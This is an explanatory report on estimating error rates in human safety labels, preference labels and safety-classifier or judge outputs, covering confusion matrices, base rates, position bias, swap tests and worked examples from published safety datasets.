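# Estimating error rates of human safety-preference labels and safety classifier outputs

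## What is a safety label, and what does its error rate mean?

A safety label is a recorded judgement about whether a piece of text is harmful. The text may be a request that someone types to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or both, and the judgement may come from a person or a program. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to teach a model which requests to refuse, to train the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and to measure how often it misbehaves. Some of the labels are wrong, and the error rate of a set of labels is the share that are wrong. This rate depends on which labels are counted in the denominator and what standard is used to decide that a label is wrong. Published figures that look alike often differ in one or the other.

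A rater is a person who labels examples, and a judge is a language model that does the same job. An example's observed label is the one it carries in the dataset. Checking whether an observed label is wrong requires comparing it with a reference label, which comes from a more trusted process and is treated as correct for the purpose of measurement.

### What raters and judges record

The simplest label is a binary harm tag, safe or unsafe. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, by Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) at Peking University, describes a large public dataset that includes this tag and most of the other common forms. Llama-family models answered 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models, to produce 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. More than 28 annotators, working with an AI system, tagged each pair for safety, sorted the harms into 19 categories, from insults to human trafficking, and graded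 each unsafe pair on three levels of severity. A person can recover from a minor harm without outside help, while a severe harm typically affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

The same dataset holds 166,800 preference labels, each recording which of two answers to one question a rater judged better or safer. Preference labels have their own error measures because the preferred answer only has to be less bad than the other. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that the preferred answer in PKU-SafeRLHF is often harmful.

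Severity scales vary considerably between projects. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds "controversial" between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on who is running the application. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, gave their annotators four options (completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful, completely harmful) and then merged them into two for training. Counting errors on a safe/unsafe basis requires choosing such a cut, and labels are least reliable for items near it. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text with five safety levels, tested this by asking annotators which of two items was riskier, or whether they were equally risky. The annotators' answers matched the dataset's ordering 61.8% of the time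 when the items were on neighbouring levels and 80.2% of the time when they were at least two levels apart. Annotators reversed the ordering in only about 16% and 6% of cases, respectively, so most mismatches came from annotators rating the items equally risky when the dataset put them on different levels.

The remaining kind of label comes from a machine. For Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's team assembled 1.19 million training examples, human-annotated and synthetic, and had several of its own language models label the unlabelled ones by vote. The team checked the result against a small set that people had labelled and found high agreement, but still reported some remaining "annotation noise". *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, takes its labels from a majority vote of five models from five companies, each of which reads a written rule and decides whether the text breaks it. Human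 annotators who labelled a sample agreed with the vote 81.6% of the time on average. The agreement rate alone does not show whether the models or the people were wrong in the other 18.4% of cases.

### What the labels feed

Safety annotations label training data, supply reward signals during training and make evaluation possible (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*). An error does different damage in each use.

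Preference labels are mostly used to train reward models, which learn to score answers the way raters would. Those scores then steer the chatbot's training. Ji and colleagues train one reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, which learns from both the binary tags and the pairwise choices. Refusal training uses labels on prompts and treats each request as either safe or unsafe. A harmless request labeled unsafe therefore trains the model to refuse harmless requests, and a harmful request labeled safe trains it to comply with harmful ones.

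OpenAI has partly moved away from that scheme. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the newer one, in which labels attach to the answer. A judge that can read the company's written policy first removes training examples whose answers are unsafe. In the later, reinforcement-learning stage the model earns a reward

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Since the two multiply, a mistaken safety score of 0 wipes out the reward for an excellent and harmless answer. A mistaken score of 1 pays in full for a harmful one, provided it is helpful.

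The most direct use of safety labels is to train classifiers that filter content, blocking any request or reply they classify as unsafe. Qwen3Guard is one such classifier. Its developers also use it as a source of reward when training other models, so its errors can affect both what a filter blocks and how a chatbot behaves.

BeaverTails, another public dataset from the Peking University group, contains some plain labelling errors. In one item, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant answers that this cannot be done legally. The item is labelled "unsafe". *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the label errors that its algorithm found, along with one in the opposite direction, where a reply that supplies a string of insults for French people is labelled "safe". The Amazon error may have occurred because the rater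 judged the question instead of the response. Many safety datasets hold both a prompt and a response but only one binary label, and Oesterling and colleagues note that raters may conflate the two even when the instructions tell them to judge the response alone. A filter trained on enough refusals mislabelled this way would learn to block them.

### Wrong by which standard?

Probably nobody would defend the Amazon label, but most disputed labels are less clear-cut. Whether they count as errors depends on the standard used to check them. Three standards are common: a written policy, the verdict of an expert or adjudicator, and the rater's own considered judgement.

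Under the written-policy standard, a label is wrong if it departs from what the policy requires, whatever the rater personally thinks. This standard only makes sense if the raters had a detailed policy to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran a small experiment on this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They asked three groups of 20 annotators to mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and any two members agreed on 73.9% of posts on average. Another group had detailed guidelines and agreed on 93.7%. The control group had only a one-paragraph definition of hate speech and agreed on 72.5%, no better than the group using their personal feelings. High agreement doesn't show that the labels were right, but it suggests that the people with detailed guidelines were applying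 a common rule, so departures from that rule can be counted as errors.

A correct label can also become wrong when the policy changes. OpenAI's older rule on illicit behaviour had the model refuse any prompt that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the revision that Yuan and colleagues describe, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Someone who asks for the most effective strategies of car thieves may now get a broad overview of well-known methods. Labels that marked such overviews "unsafe" under the old rule are now errors, even though the raters applied that rule correctly.

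Classifiers have the same problem when they are tested on datasets built under different policies. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The report gives F1 scores for both modes, on a scale from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed harms and false alarms. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest version scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On the Aegis dataset, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Since the underlying model is the same in all four cases, a good part of the apparent error must come from a mismatch between the classifier's policy and the dataset's.

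When a policy leaves too much open or the subject requires training, labels are usually checked against an expert or adjudicated verdict. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting mental-health crises in online posts, compared its human labels with the outputs of GPT and Claude models and found conflicts on 131 of 600 test items. A board-certified psychologist then confirmed or revised each of the 131 labels. Here a label is wrong if the psychologist overturns it. The psychologist did not review the other 469 labels, so any errors that the raters and the models shared remained. Sometimes models supply most of the verdicts. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, three experts inspect samples. Cases outside the samples keep either the unanimous label of the initial model judges or the judgement of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8.

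Under the third standard, raters check their own labels. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied it outside safety, to the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. They upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8%. So 11.4% of these judgements fail when annotators check their own work and 17.2% fail when their peers check it.

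Which figure counts as the error rate depends on the use, so any reported error rate should name the standard it was measured against. A developer who wants a classifier to enforce a policy should measure its errors against that policy. For clinical risk, the psychologist's reading is among the best standards. When the dataset is supposed to record what people think, the natural standard is the rater's own second look, which catches slips without overruling anyone's opinion. Whether two raters who still disagree after a second look can both be right is a separate and harder question.

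### The confusion matrix

Once a standard is fixed, every item has a reference label and an observed label, each either safe or unsafe. This report treats "unsafe" as the positive class, meaning the one to detect, as Ji and colleagues do for their filter. An unsafe item is a hit if labelled unsafe and a miss, or false negative, if labelled safe. A safe item is a false alarm, or false positive, if labelled unsafe and a correct pass if labelled safe.

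Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items, of which 5% are truly unsafe. The labeller, human or machine, flags 90% of the unsafe items and correctly passes 95% of the safe ones. This gives 450 hits and 50 misses among the 500 unsafe items, and 9,025 correct passes and 475 false alarms among the 9,500 safe items.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 450 (hits) | 50 (misses) | 500 |
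| Truly safe | 475 (false alarms) | 9,025 (correct passes) | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

This table is the confusion matrix. Each of the usual rates is one of its cells, or the sum of two, divided by a total, and it matters which total is used.

| Rate | Cells | Denominator | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | hits + misses | all items | 5% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | hits | truly unsafe | 90% |
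| False-negative rate | misses | truly unsafe | 10% |
| Specificity | correct passes | truly safe | 95% |
| False-positive rate | false alarms | truly safe | 5% |
| Precision | hits | labelled unsafe | 48.6% |
| False-omission rate | misses | labelled safe | 0.55% |
| Accuracy | hits + correct passes | all items | 94.75% |
| Overall error rate | misses + false alarms | all items | 5.25% |

F1 and Youden's J are common composite scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which equals twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits and all the errors, here 900/1,425, or 63.2%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.85. It is zero for a labeller that does no better than chance.

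Accuracy can be misleading when unsafe items are rare. A labeller that called everything safe without reading it would be right on all 9,500 safe items and wrong on the 500 unsafe ones, for an accuracy of 95%. That is higher than the 94.75% of a labeller that finds nine unsafe items in ten. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier that always predicts "no" for an event with a 1% base rate is 99% accurate and detects nothing. The overall error rate is 100% minus accuracy, so it has the same defect. The labeller that finds nine unsafe items in ten has an error rate of 5.25%, which doesn't show that 475 of its 525 errors are false alarms.

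Work on training with bad labels usually arranges the same information as a noise transition matrix. The survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, defines its entries as

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{observed label } j \mid \text{true label } i).$$

Each row belongs to a true class and adds up to one. With safe listed before unsafe, the labeller above has

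$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix},$$

so for two classes the matrix holds specificity and the false-positive rate in its top row, and the false-negative rate and sensitivity in its bottom row. If both classes go wrong at the same rate, the noise is symmetric. This labeller's noise is asymmetric, because it mislabels unsafe items twice as often as safe ones.

Using a single matrix for a whole dataset means assuming that all items of one class are equally likely to be mislabelled. That is rarely believable for safety data, where a disguised request is harder to judge than a blunt one. Zhu and colleagues therefore define the matrix as $T(x)$, a function of the text $x$, but estimate it by treating it as constant within groups of similar texts. Error that varies from item to item is called instance-dependent noise.

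### The truth given the label

People often confuse sensitivity and precision, which both have the number of hits (unsafe items labelled unsafe) as the numerator. Sensitivity is the fraction of unsafe items that are labelled unsafe, $P(\text{labelled unsafe} \mid \text{unsafe})$. Precision is the fraction of items labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, $P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{labelled unsafe})$. In the example they are 90% and 48.6%, so more than half of the items labelled unsafe are actually safe.

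What connects them is the base rate. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $q$ for the false-positive rate. Out of all items, a fraction $\pi s$ are hits and a fraction $(1-\pi)q$ are false alarms, and everything labelled unsafe is one or the other. So

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) q}.$$

Put in 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 and the result is 0.045/0.0925, which is 48.6% again.

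Precision is easier to estimate in one's head with the ratio $s/q$, the number of times likelier a labeller is to flag an unsafe item than a safe one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses this ratio for tools that predict violent re-arrest. The labeller above has a ratio of 18. At a base rate of 5%, safe items outnumber unsafe ones 19 to 1. Because 18 is slightly less than 19, precision is slightly under one half. At a base rate of 1%, the labeller would need a ratio of 99 for half of its "unsafe" labels to be correct.

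The next table keeps the labeller fixed, at 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and changes only the share of unsafe items among the 10,000.

| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Precision | Safe labels that are wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 4,750 | 94.7% | 9.5% | 92.5% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 9,025 | 48.6% | 0.55% | 94.75% |
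| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 15.4% | 0.11% | 94.95% |

This labeller's unsafe labels are correct 95% of the time on a balanced benchmark, half safe and half unsafe, but only 15% of the time on ordinary traffic in which one message in a hundred is unsafe. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for a system that intervenes in suspicious calls and transactions. If the system catches 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of benign interactions alone, its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% when one in a thousand is. To bring precision back to 47.4% at the lower base rate, the system would have to leave 99.9% of benign interactions alone, a tenfold cut in false alarms.

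This matters for training data because developers often build datasets out of whatever a detector flags. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) warns that this practice can cause what its subtitle calls "silent contamination". The paper does not claim to have discovered the mechanism, which psychologists have long called the base-rate fallacy, but measures it in a dataset already in use. If a team ran the example labeller over its 10,000 items and saved the 925 flagged ones as a collection of "harmful" text, 51.4% of the collection would be harmless. The team could not tell this from the labeller's sensitivity and specificity alone. Only about one in 180 of the items labelled safe would be wrong, but those errors would include a tenth of all the unsafe material.

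Sensitivity and specificity are more stable than precision because neither formula contains the base rate. But if noise depends on the instance, they still change whenever the mix of easy and hard items changes, even if the base rate doesn't.

### Reading a published matrix

A recent paper shows how easily the denominators slip. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) developed SARSteer, a method that makes models which listen to speech more likely to refuse harmful spoken requests. To measure how often an attack still got through, they used a judge, a small language model that other researchers had trained on human verdicts. They then checked the judge. Annotators labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without knowing which model had produced each one, whether the defence was switched on, or what the judge had decided. The sample covered five speech models, with and without the defence, plus some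 deliberate attacks. With the human label as the reference, the matrix is this:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Human: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

The judge and the humans agree on 454 of 500 responses, or 90.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.811. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses, so its false-negative rate is 1.6%. Lin and colleagues give this rate as "only 3/500", but that figure, 0.6%, is the share of all responses that were misses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses, so its false-positive rate is 13.7%, whereas dividing by 500 would give 8.6%.

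In this case, the judge still appears to catch most harmful responses after the correction, since 1.6% is low, but three misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 0.6% figure is misleading because it depends on how many safe responses are in the sample. If the annotators had added 500 harmless responses, all correctly passed by the judge, the misses would be 3 in 1,000 and the "false-negative rate" would halve, while the corrected rate would still be 3/186. The judge would be no better at detecting unsafe responses, so the uncorrected figure can't measure that ability.

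Suppose a developer runs this judge on 10,000 responses, of which 5% are unsafe, and its error rates stay the same. At a false-positive rate of 13.7%, it would raise about 1,300 false alarms among the 9,500 safe responses. A developer who mistook 8.6% for the false-positive rate would expect about 820. The judge would also correctly flag about 492 of the 500 unsafe responses, so its precision would be about 27%, compared with 81% (183/226) in the published sample, where more than a third of the responses were unsafe.

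Lin and colleagues examined each of the 43 false alarms and found a single pattern. The speech model starts with a clear refusal, then adds something harmless about the topic, perhaps why the request is dangerous or what a legitimate alternative would be, and the judge flags the response because of the topic. This is instance-dependent noise. The 13.7% false-alarm rate is an average over plain safe answers, which the judge seems to label well, and refusals with explanations, which it often mislabels. The rate would be higher for a chatbot that explains its refusals more often.

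They also conclude that the judge's figures are upper bounds on the true rate of successful attacks, because its bias "strictly" goes in one direction. The three misses show that the bias isn't strictly in one direction, but the conclusion still holds for the totals, where the judge labels 45.2% of the responses unsafe and the humans label 37.2% unsafe. With these error rates, false alarms will outnumber misses as long as fewer than about 89% of responses are truly unsafe.

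In their relabelling study, Ferrao and colleagues describe shares of the whole sample as if they were shares of smaller groups. They had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety filters. After the students' four-point ratings were reduced to two classes, 27.5% of the prompts had a different label from the original. They report that 15.2% of prompts originally marked safe became harmful, and 12.3% of those originally marked harmful became safe. But these percentages add up to 27.5%, and the accompanying figure gives its cells as percentages of all prompts, so 15.2% is the share of the whole sample that moved from safe to harmful. If half of the prompts had originally been marked safe, the students would have overturned 30.4% of the safe labels. That would be a false-omission rate, because its denominator is the number of prompts originally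 marked safe. The false-negative rate of the original labels is the number of prompts that moved from safe to harmful divided by the number that the students called harmful.

None of these figures applies to WildGuardMix as a whole, because Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, prompts that a set of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65.

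## How do preference labels differ from category labels?

A preference label ranks one response above another, and datasets usually store it as a pair of responses marked "chosen" and "rejected". It doesn't put either response in a class, whereas a confusion matrix needs every item to have a true class. A preference label is wrong only when the rejected response was the better one, and the flip rate is the share of pairs where this happens.

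### One error rate instead of two

Suppose a trusted reviewer rechecks 1,000 chosen/rejected pairs and finds that the rejected response was better in 250 of them. The flip rate is 25%, and a confusion matrix would add no information. Its rows would be the reviewer's judgments, "chosen response is better" (750 pairs) and "rejected response is better" (250 pairs), but one of its two columns would be empty because every observed label is "chosen response is better". Sensitivity would be 100% and specificity zero for any dataset.

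A second class appears if the labels are coded by where the responses stood on the rater's screen. Let "first response is better" be one class and "second response is better" the other. Suppose a rater picks the better response 80% of the time when it comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. With "first" listed before "second", the transition matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.20 \\ 0.30 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}.$$

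A rater might err on 20% of pairs when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second. Unlike the classes in ordinary asymmetric noise, "first" and "second" depend on an arbitrary choice of order, so swapping the responses changes the label but not the underlying judgement. If the better response comes first in half of the pairs, the flip rate is the average of the two error rates, 25%. The gap between them measures position bias, which raises this rater's accuracy by 5 points when the better response comes first and lowers it by 5 when it comes second, so the rater picks the first response 55% of the time.

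More generally, if the better response comes first in a share $\pi$ of pairs, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the error rates when it comes first and second, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \pi\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_2.$$

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) uses this to show that, for training a reward model, noise with two position-coded error rates is equivalent to noise with their average rate.

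Their example also shows that an average flip rate can hide which pairs are mislabeled. An annotator always prefers answers from GPT-4 to answers from the older GPT-3.5, whatever their quality. If GPT-3.5 wrote the better answer in 20% of pairs, this annotator has a flip rate of 20%, the same as someone who mislabels a random fifth of the pairs. The random errors mostly weaken the signal. The first annotator's errors all fall on the pairs where GPT-3.5 did better, so a model trained on those labels would probably learn to imitate GPT-4's manner, including where it is worse. A single flip rate therefore hides instance-dependent noise, as a single matrix does for category labels.

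Measuring errors in preference labels requires knowing which response the dataset counts as the winner. In the harmlessness half of PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues label the *more* harmful response as the winner, because those pairs train a model that scores harm. Reading the winner as the safer response would reverse every one of those labels.

### Position bias and the swap test

Raters who pick one position more often than the other may be biased toward it, or the better responses may have appeared there more often. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset of human ratings and preferences, reports a 5.1% tilt toward the second response but could not identify the cause. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have been more impressed by the response they read last.

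One way to distinguish the two explanations is to have people rate each response on its own. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses. The annotators chose the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%, with no preference in the rest. The same annotators also rated every response separately on a five-point scale, and 23% of the ratings for "first" responses were the top score, against 16% for "second" responses. Because the first responses got better ratings even without a comparison, Dsouza and Kovatchev attributed the imbalance to quality.

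Controlling the order of responses is a cleaner way to measure position bias. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people four responses at a time in random order, so without position bias each position should have won 25% of the time. The actual shares ranged from 23.2% to 28.6%, and only the last position had a significant advantage. Language models simulating those users ranked the first position best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. Human position bias looks small in these studies, but it can be one of the main sources of error for AI judges.

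The standard check for pairs is a swap test, in which the judge sees every pair in both orders. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which evaluates judges of generated images, measures bias as accuracy in the original order minus accuracy in the reversed order. By this measure the 80/70 rater has a bias of 10 points, twice the 5 points above, because the two orders are compared with each other instead of with their average. Published figures use both conventions.

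Skipping this test can make an evaluator look much more accurate than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that predicts which of two replies people preferred in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. The first version of the work tested the evaluator with the preferred reply always in first place and reported 94.9% accuracy. When its developers reran the test in both orders, the evaluator picked whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. With a random order, its accuracy would have been 57.1%, which implies it was right only about 19% of the time when the preferred reply came second. In the terms above, its flip rate was 43% and its position bias was 38 points.

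You can also run a swap test without reference labels by counting how often the judge changes its verdict when the order changes. Some papers call this a flip rate too, so I will call it the reversal rate to avoid confusion.

 *JEV versus LLMs*, discussed next, is one of them.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a model to compare pairs of statements in replications of political-science studies. Repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so most reversals came from the order rather than randomness in the model. In the first study, the model favored the second statement by about 4 points. In the second study, it had almost no average preference for either position because reversals in the two directions cancelled out. A judge can therefore have an average position bias near zero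 and still change its choice with the order in about one pair out of twelve.

If a judge reverses its verdict when the two responses are swapped, one of the verdicts was wrong, unless the responses were tied. Ties aside, a reversal rate of 8.8% implies an error rate of at least 4.4% across the two orders. The error rate could be much higher, because a judge that is wrong about a pair in both orders doesn't reverse its verdict.

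Randomising the order doesn't lower the flip rate. The 80/70 rater is still wrong on 25% of pairs, but the errors no longer favour one side of the dataset. Asking in both orders and averaging the scores can do better. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this on models that grade text by choosing one of five listed scores. Some models tended to choose scores near the top of the list, and others chose scores near the bottom. Balancing the positions improved agreement with human graders in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the most biased models, and made no detectable difference in the other four.

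### Close calls

Raters make more mistakes when two responses are nearly as good as each other. The usual way to describe this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and underlies most reward models. It gives each response $a$ a hidden score, or reward, $r(a)$, and sets the probability that a rater prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ at

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a_1) - r(a_2))}}.$$

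Only the gap between the rewards, called the margin, matters.

| Reward gap | Rater picks the better response | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as much as on the rater. If every pair in a dataset has a gap of 2, the flip rate is about 12%. Replacing half of them with pairs whose gap is 0.2 raises it to 28%, even though the rater is just as careful. Comparing two outputs of the same model tends to produce closer pairs, and so more flips, than comparing a strong model with a weak one.

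It is debatable whether the flips on close pairs are errors at all. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who picks the slightly worse response has done nothing unusual: 45 raters in 100 would do the same. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, take this view. They separate labelling into two stages. First the rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, which they treat as genuine human preference. Then something external, such as distraction or deliberate tampering, may flip the recorded label, with a probability $\varepsilon$ that varies from pair to pair. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the better response at the first stage, the probability that the recorded label names it is

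$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

If 10% of labels flip at the second stage, the share of labels in favor of the worse response rises from 12% to 20% on pairs with a gap of 2, but only from 45% to 46% on pairs with a gap of 0.2. These flips are almost undetectable on close pairs, where they also do the least damage.

The two stages are hard to tell apart in data. Labels that name the better response 80% of the time could come from a gap of 2 with 10% of labels flipped, or from a gap of 1.4 with none flipped. Xu and colleagues separate the stages by assuming that the flip probability depends on a few measurable features of the pair, including the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and the reward gap that the model being trained assigns to them. If that assumption is wrong, their estimates may be wrong too.

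Whether to count a close call as an error depends on the standard. Choosing the slightly worse response is an error if the reference is an expert's ranking, but if the reference is the rater's own second look, it is an error only if the rater would take the choice back. For safety data, I think it is sensible to let the reference reviewer answer "no clear difference", and to report both the share of pairs that get this answer and the flip rate on the rest. A flip rate of 10% on clear pairs is a real problem with the labelling, while 45% on pairs that a careful reviewer can't separate is weak evidence about the raters.

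There is some evidence that errors on strong preferences matter more than errors on weak ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots with several methods and checked how often each one ranked held-out pairs correctly. The most accurate method was about 8 points ahead of the nearest baseline. Its gain came from weak preferences, and it ranked fewer of the strong ones correctly. A related method with lower accuracy produced a chatbot that wrote better responses.

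### Rating one response or comparing two

Numerical scores are an unreliable way to judge margins because people use scales inconsistently. Chittepu and colleagues note that annotators who agree on which response is better may still score the responses differently. They propose asking annotators whether their preference for A over B is stronger than their preference for C over D, which ranks the margins without numerical scores. The paper's main experiments derived these comparisons from existing scores, so they don't show how reliably people can make them.

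Rating scales are also coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score. In 7.4% of the samples, they had no preference even though the scores differed by at least one point.

Dsouza and Kovatchev ran the most direct test of the two formats. They used 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness portion and half from the harmlessness portion, each with two responses. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science labelled the items, with two students per item. In one task, they rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they either chose the better response and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither. The same students did both tasks on the same items at different times.

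In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students agreed with each other about equally when they rated responses and when they compared them. The usual argument for preference labels is that comparing is easier than scoring, so the labels should be more consistent. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences by checking which response scored higher, two students picked the same option 54% of the time, against 59% when they compared the responses directly.

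But the two formats didn't produce the same labels, even from the same person. A student's direct preference matched the preference implied by their own ratings in 60% of cases. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a choice in the other, and in 12% the student preferred opposite responses. The items that students strongly disagreed on also differed between formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

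If a flip rate is measured by scoring the two responses separately and checking whether the chosen one scored higher, some of the apparent flips will come from the change of format. The 12% is a rough guide to how many, but it comes from students who had no definition of "quality" to apply, and annotators with a detailed safety policy might contradict themselves less often. A reference label for a preference should come from a comparison made by someone who follows the same instructions as the original raters.

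### Splitting a pair into safe and unsafe

Developers sometimes make category labels from preference data by labeling the chosen response in each pair "safe" and the rejected one "unsafe". They then train a classifier on the result. This labeling creates errors even if every preference is correct.

| The two responses are really | Chosen, labelled "safe" | Rejected, labelled "unsafe" | Wrong labels |
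|---|---|---|---|
| one safe, one unsafe | right | right | 0 of 2 |
| both safe | right | wrong | 1 of 2 |
| both unsafe | wrong | right | 1 of 2 |

If a share $m$ of the pairs have two responses of the same class, and the raters are perfect, the share of wrong category labels is $m/2$. With 70% of pairs like that, 35% of the labels are wrong. Better raters can't reduce this. In a same-class pair exactly one label is wrong whichever response the rater picks. Flips add errors only in mixed pairs, where each one makes both labels wrong, so with a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ on mixed pairs the total is

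$$\frac{m}{2} + (1-m)\,\varepsilon.$$

A 10% flip rate on the remaining 30% of pairs raises the error from 35% to 38%.

The error rate can differ between safe and unsafe responses. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that are both safe, $u$ the share that are both unsafe, and $d$ the share that are mixed. With perfect raters, the false-positive rate is $s/(2s+d)$ and the false-negative rate is $u/(2u+d)$. If 60% of pairs are both safe and 10% are both unsafe, 40% of safe responses are labeled "unsafe" and 20% of unsafe responses are labeled "safe". As mixed pairs disappear, both rates approach 50%, at which point the labels carry no information.

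Zhu and colleagues ran into this when they split Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, more than 42,000 of them. With harmless listed before harmful, their estimate of the transition matrix, from an algorithm that compares the labels of similar texts, was

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.502 & 0.498 \\ 0.502 & 0.498 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two rows are identical, so harmful and harmless conversations were equally likely to be labelled "harmless", and Youden's J is zero. BERT and GPT-2, two language models fine-tuned on these labels, scored 49.7% and 50.3% on test data labelled the same way, no better than chance. The same models scored between 79% and 88% on the three other conversation datasets in the study.

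Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to splitting the pairs, since both conversations in a pair can be harmful while only one gets the harmful label. That is correct, but I doubt that it explains the whole result. By the formulas above, the matrix is exactly 50/50 only if no pairs are mixed or raters choose at random in the mixed ones. Most of the paired conversations are identical except for the last response, which probably also contributes. An algorithm that looks for similar texts will often match a conversation with its own partner, which always has the opposite label. Either way, the 50/50 figure comes from the split and doesn't mean that Anthropic's raters were guessing. When Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs whole, their algorithm flagged only 5.4% of the preferences as possible errors.

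PKU-SafeRLHF avoids the problem because it has separate safety tags. Zhu and colleagues also split its pairs, but they used the tags as labels. In the estimated matrix, 87.5% of safe responses and 89.3% of unsafe ones had the correct label.

The tags also make it possible to count mixed pairs. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found 51,166 mixed pairs among more than 300,000 in an earlier release, or about one in six. The researchers first trained a safety reward model on all the pairs, but found that including same-class pairs made it perform worse on their own test set. When they inspected the same-class pairs, they found the two responses hard to tell apart on safety, meaning the margins were small in Bradley–Terry terms.

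Kumar and colleagues reached a similar count with a different method. They had GPT-4o-mini classify every response in two datasets and kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. This left about 16% of the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 8% of the single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, partly because much of that dataset compares responses for helpfulness, where neither is likely to be harmful. Labeling every chosen response safe and every rejected one unsafe would therefore mislabel at least 41% of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses and 44% of the HH-RLHF ones.

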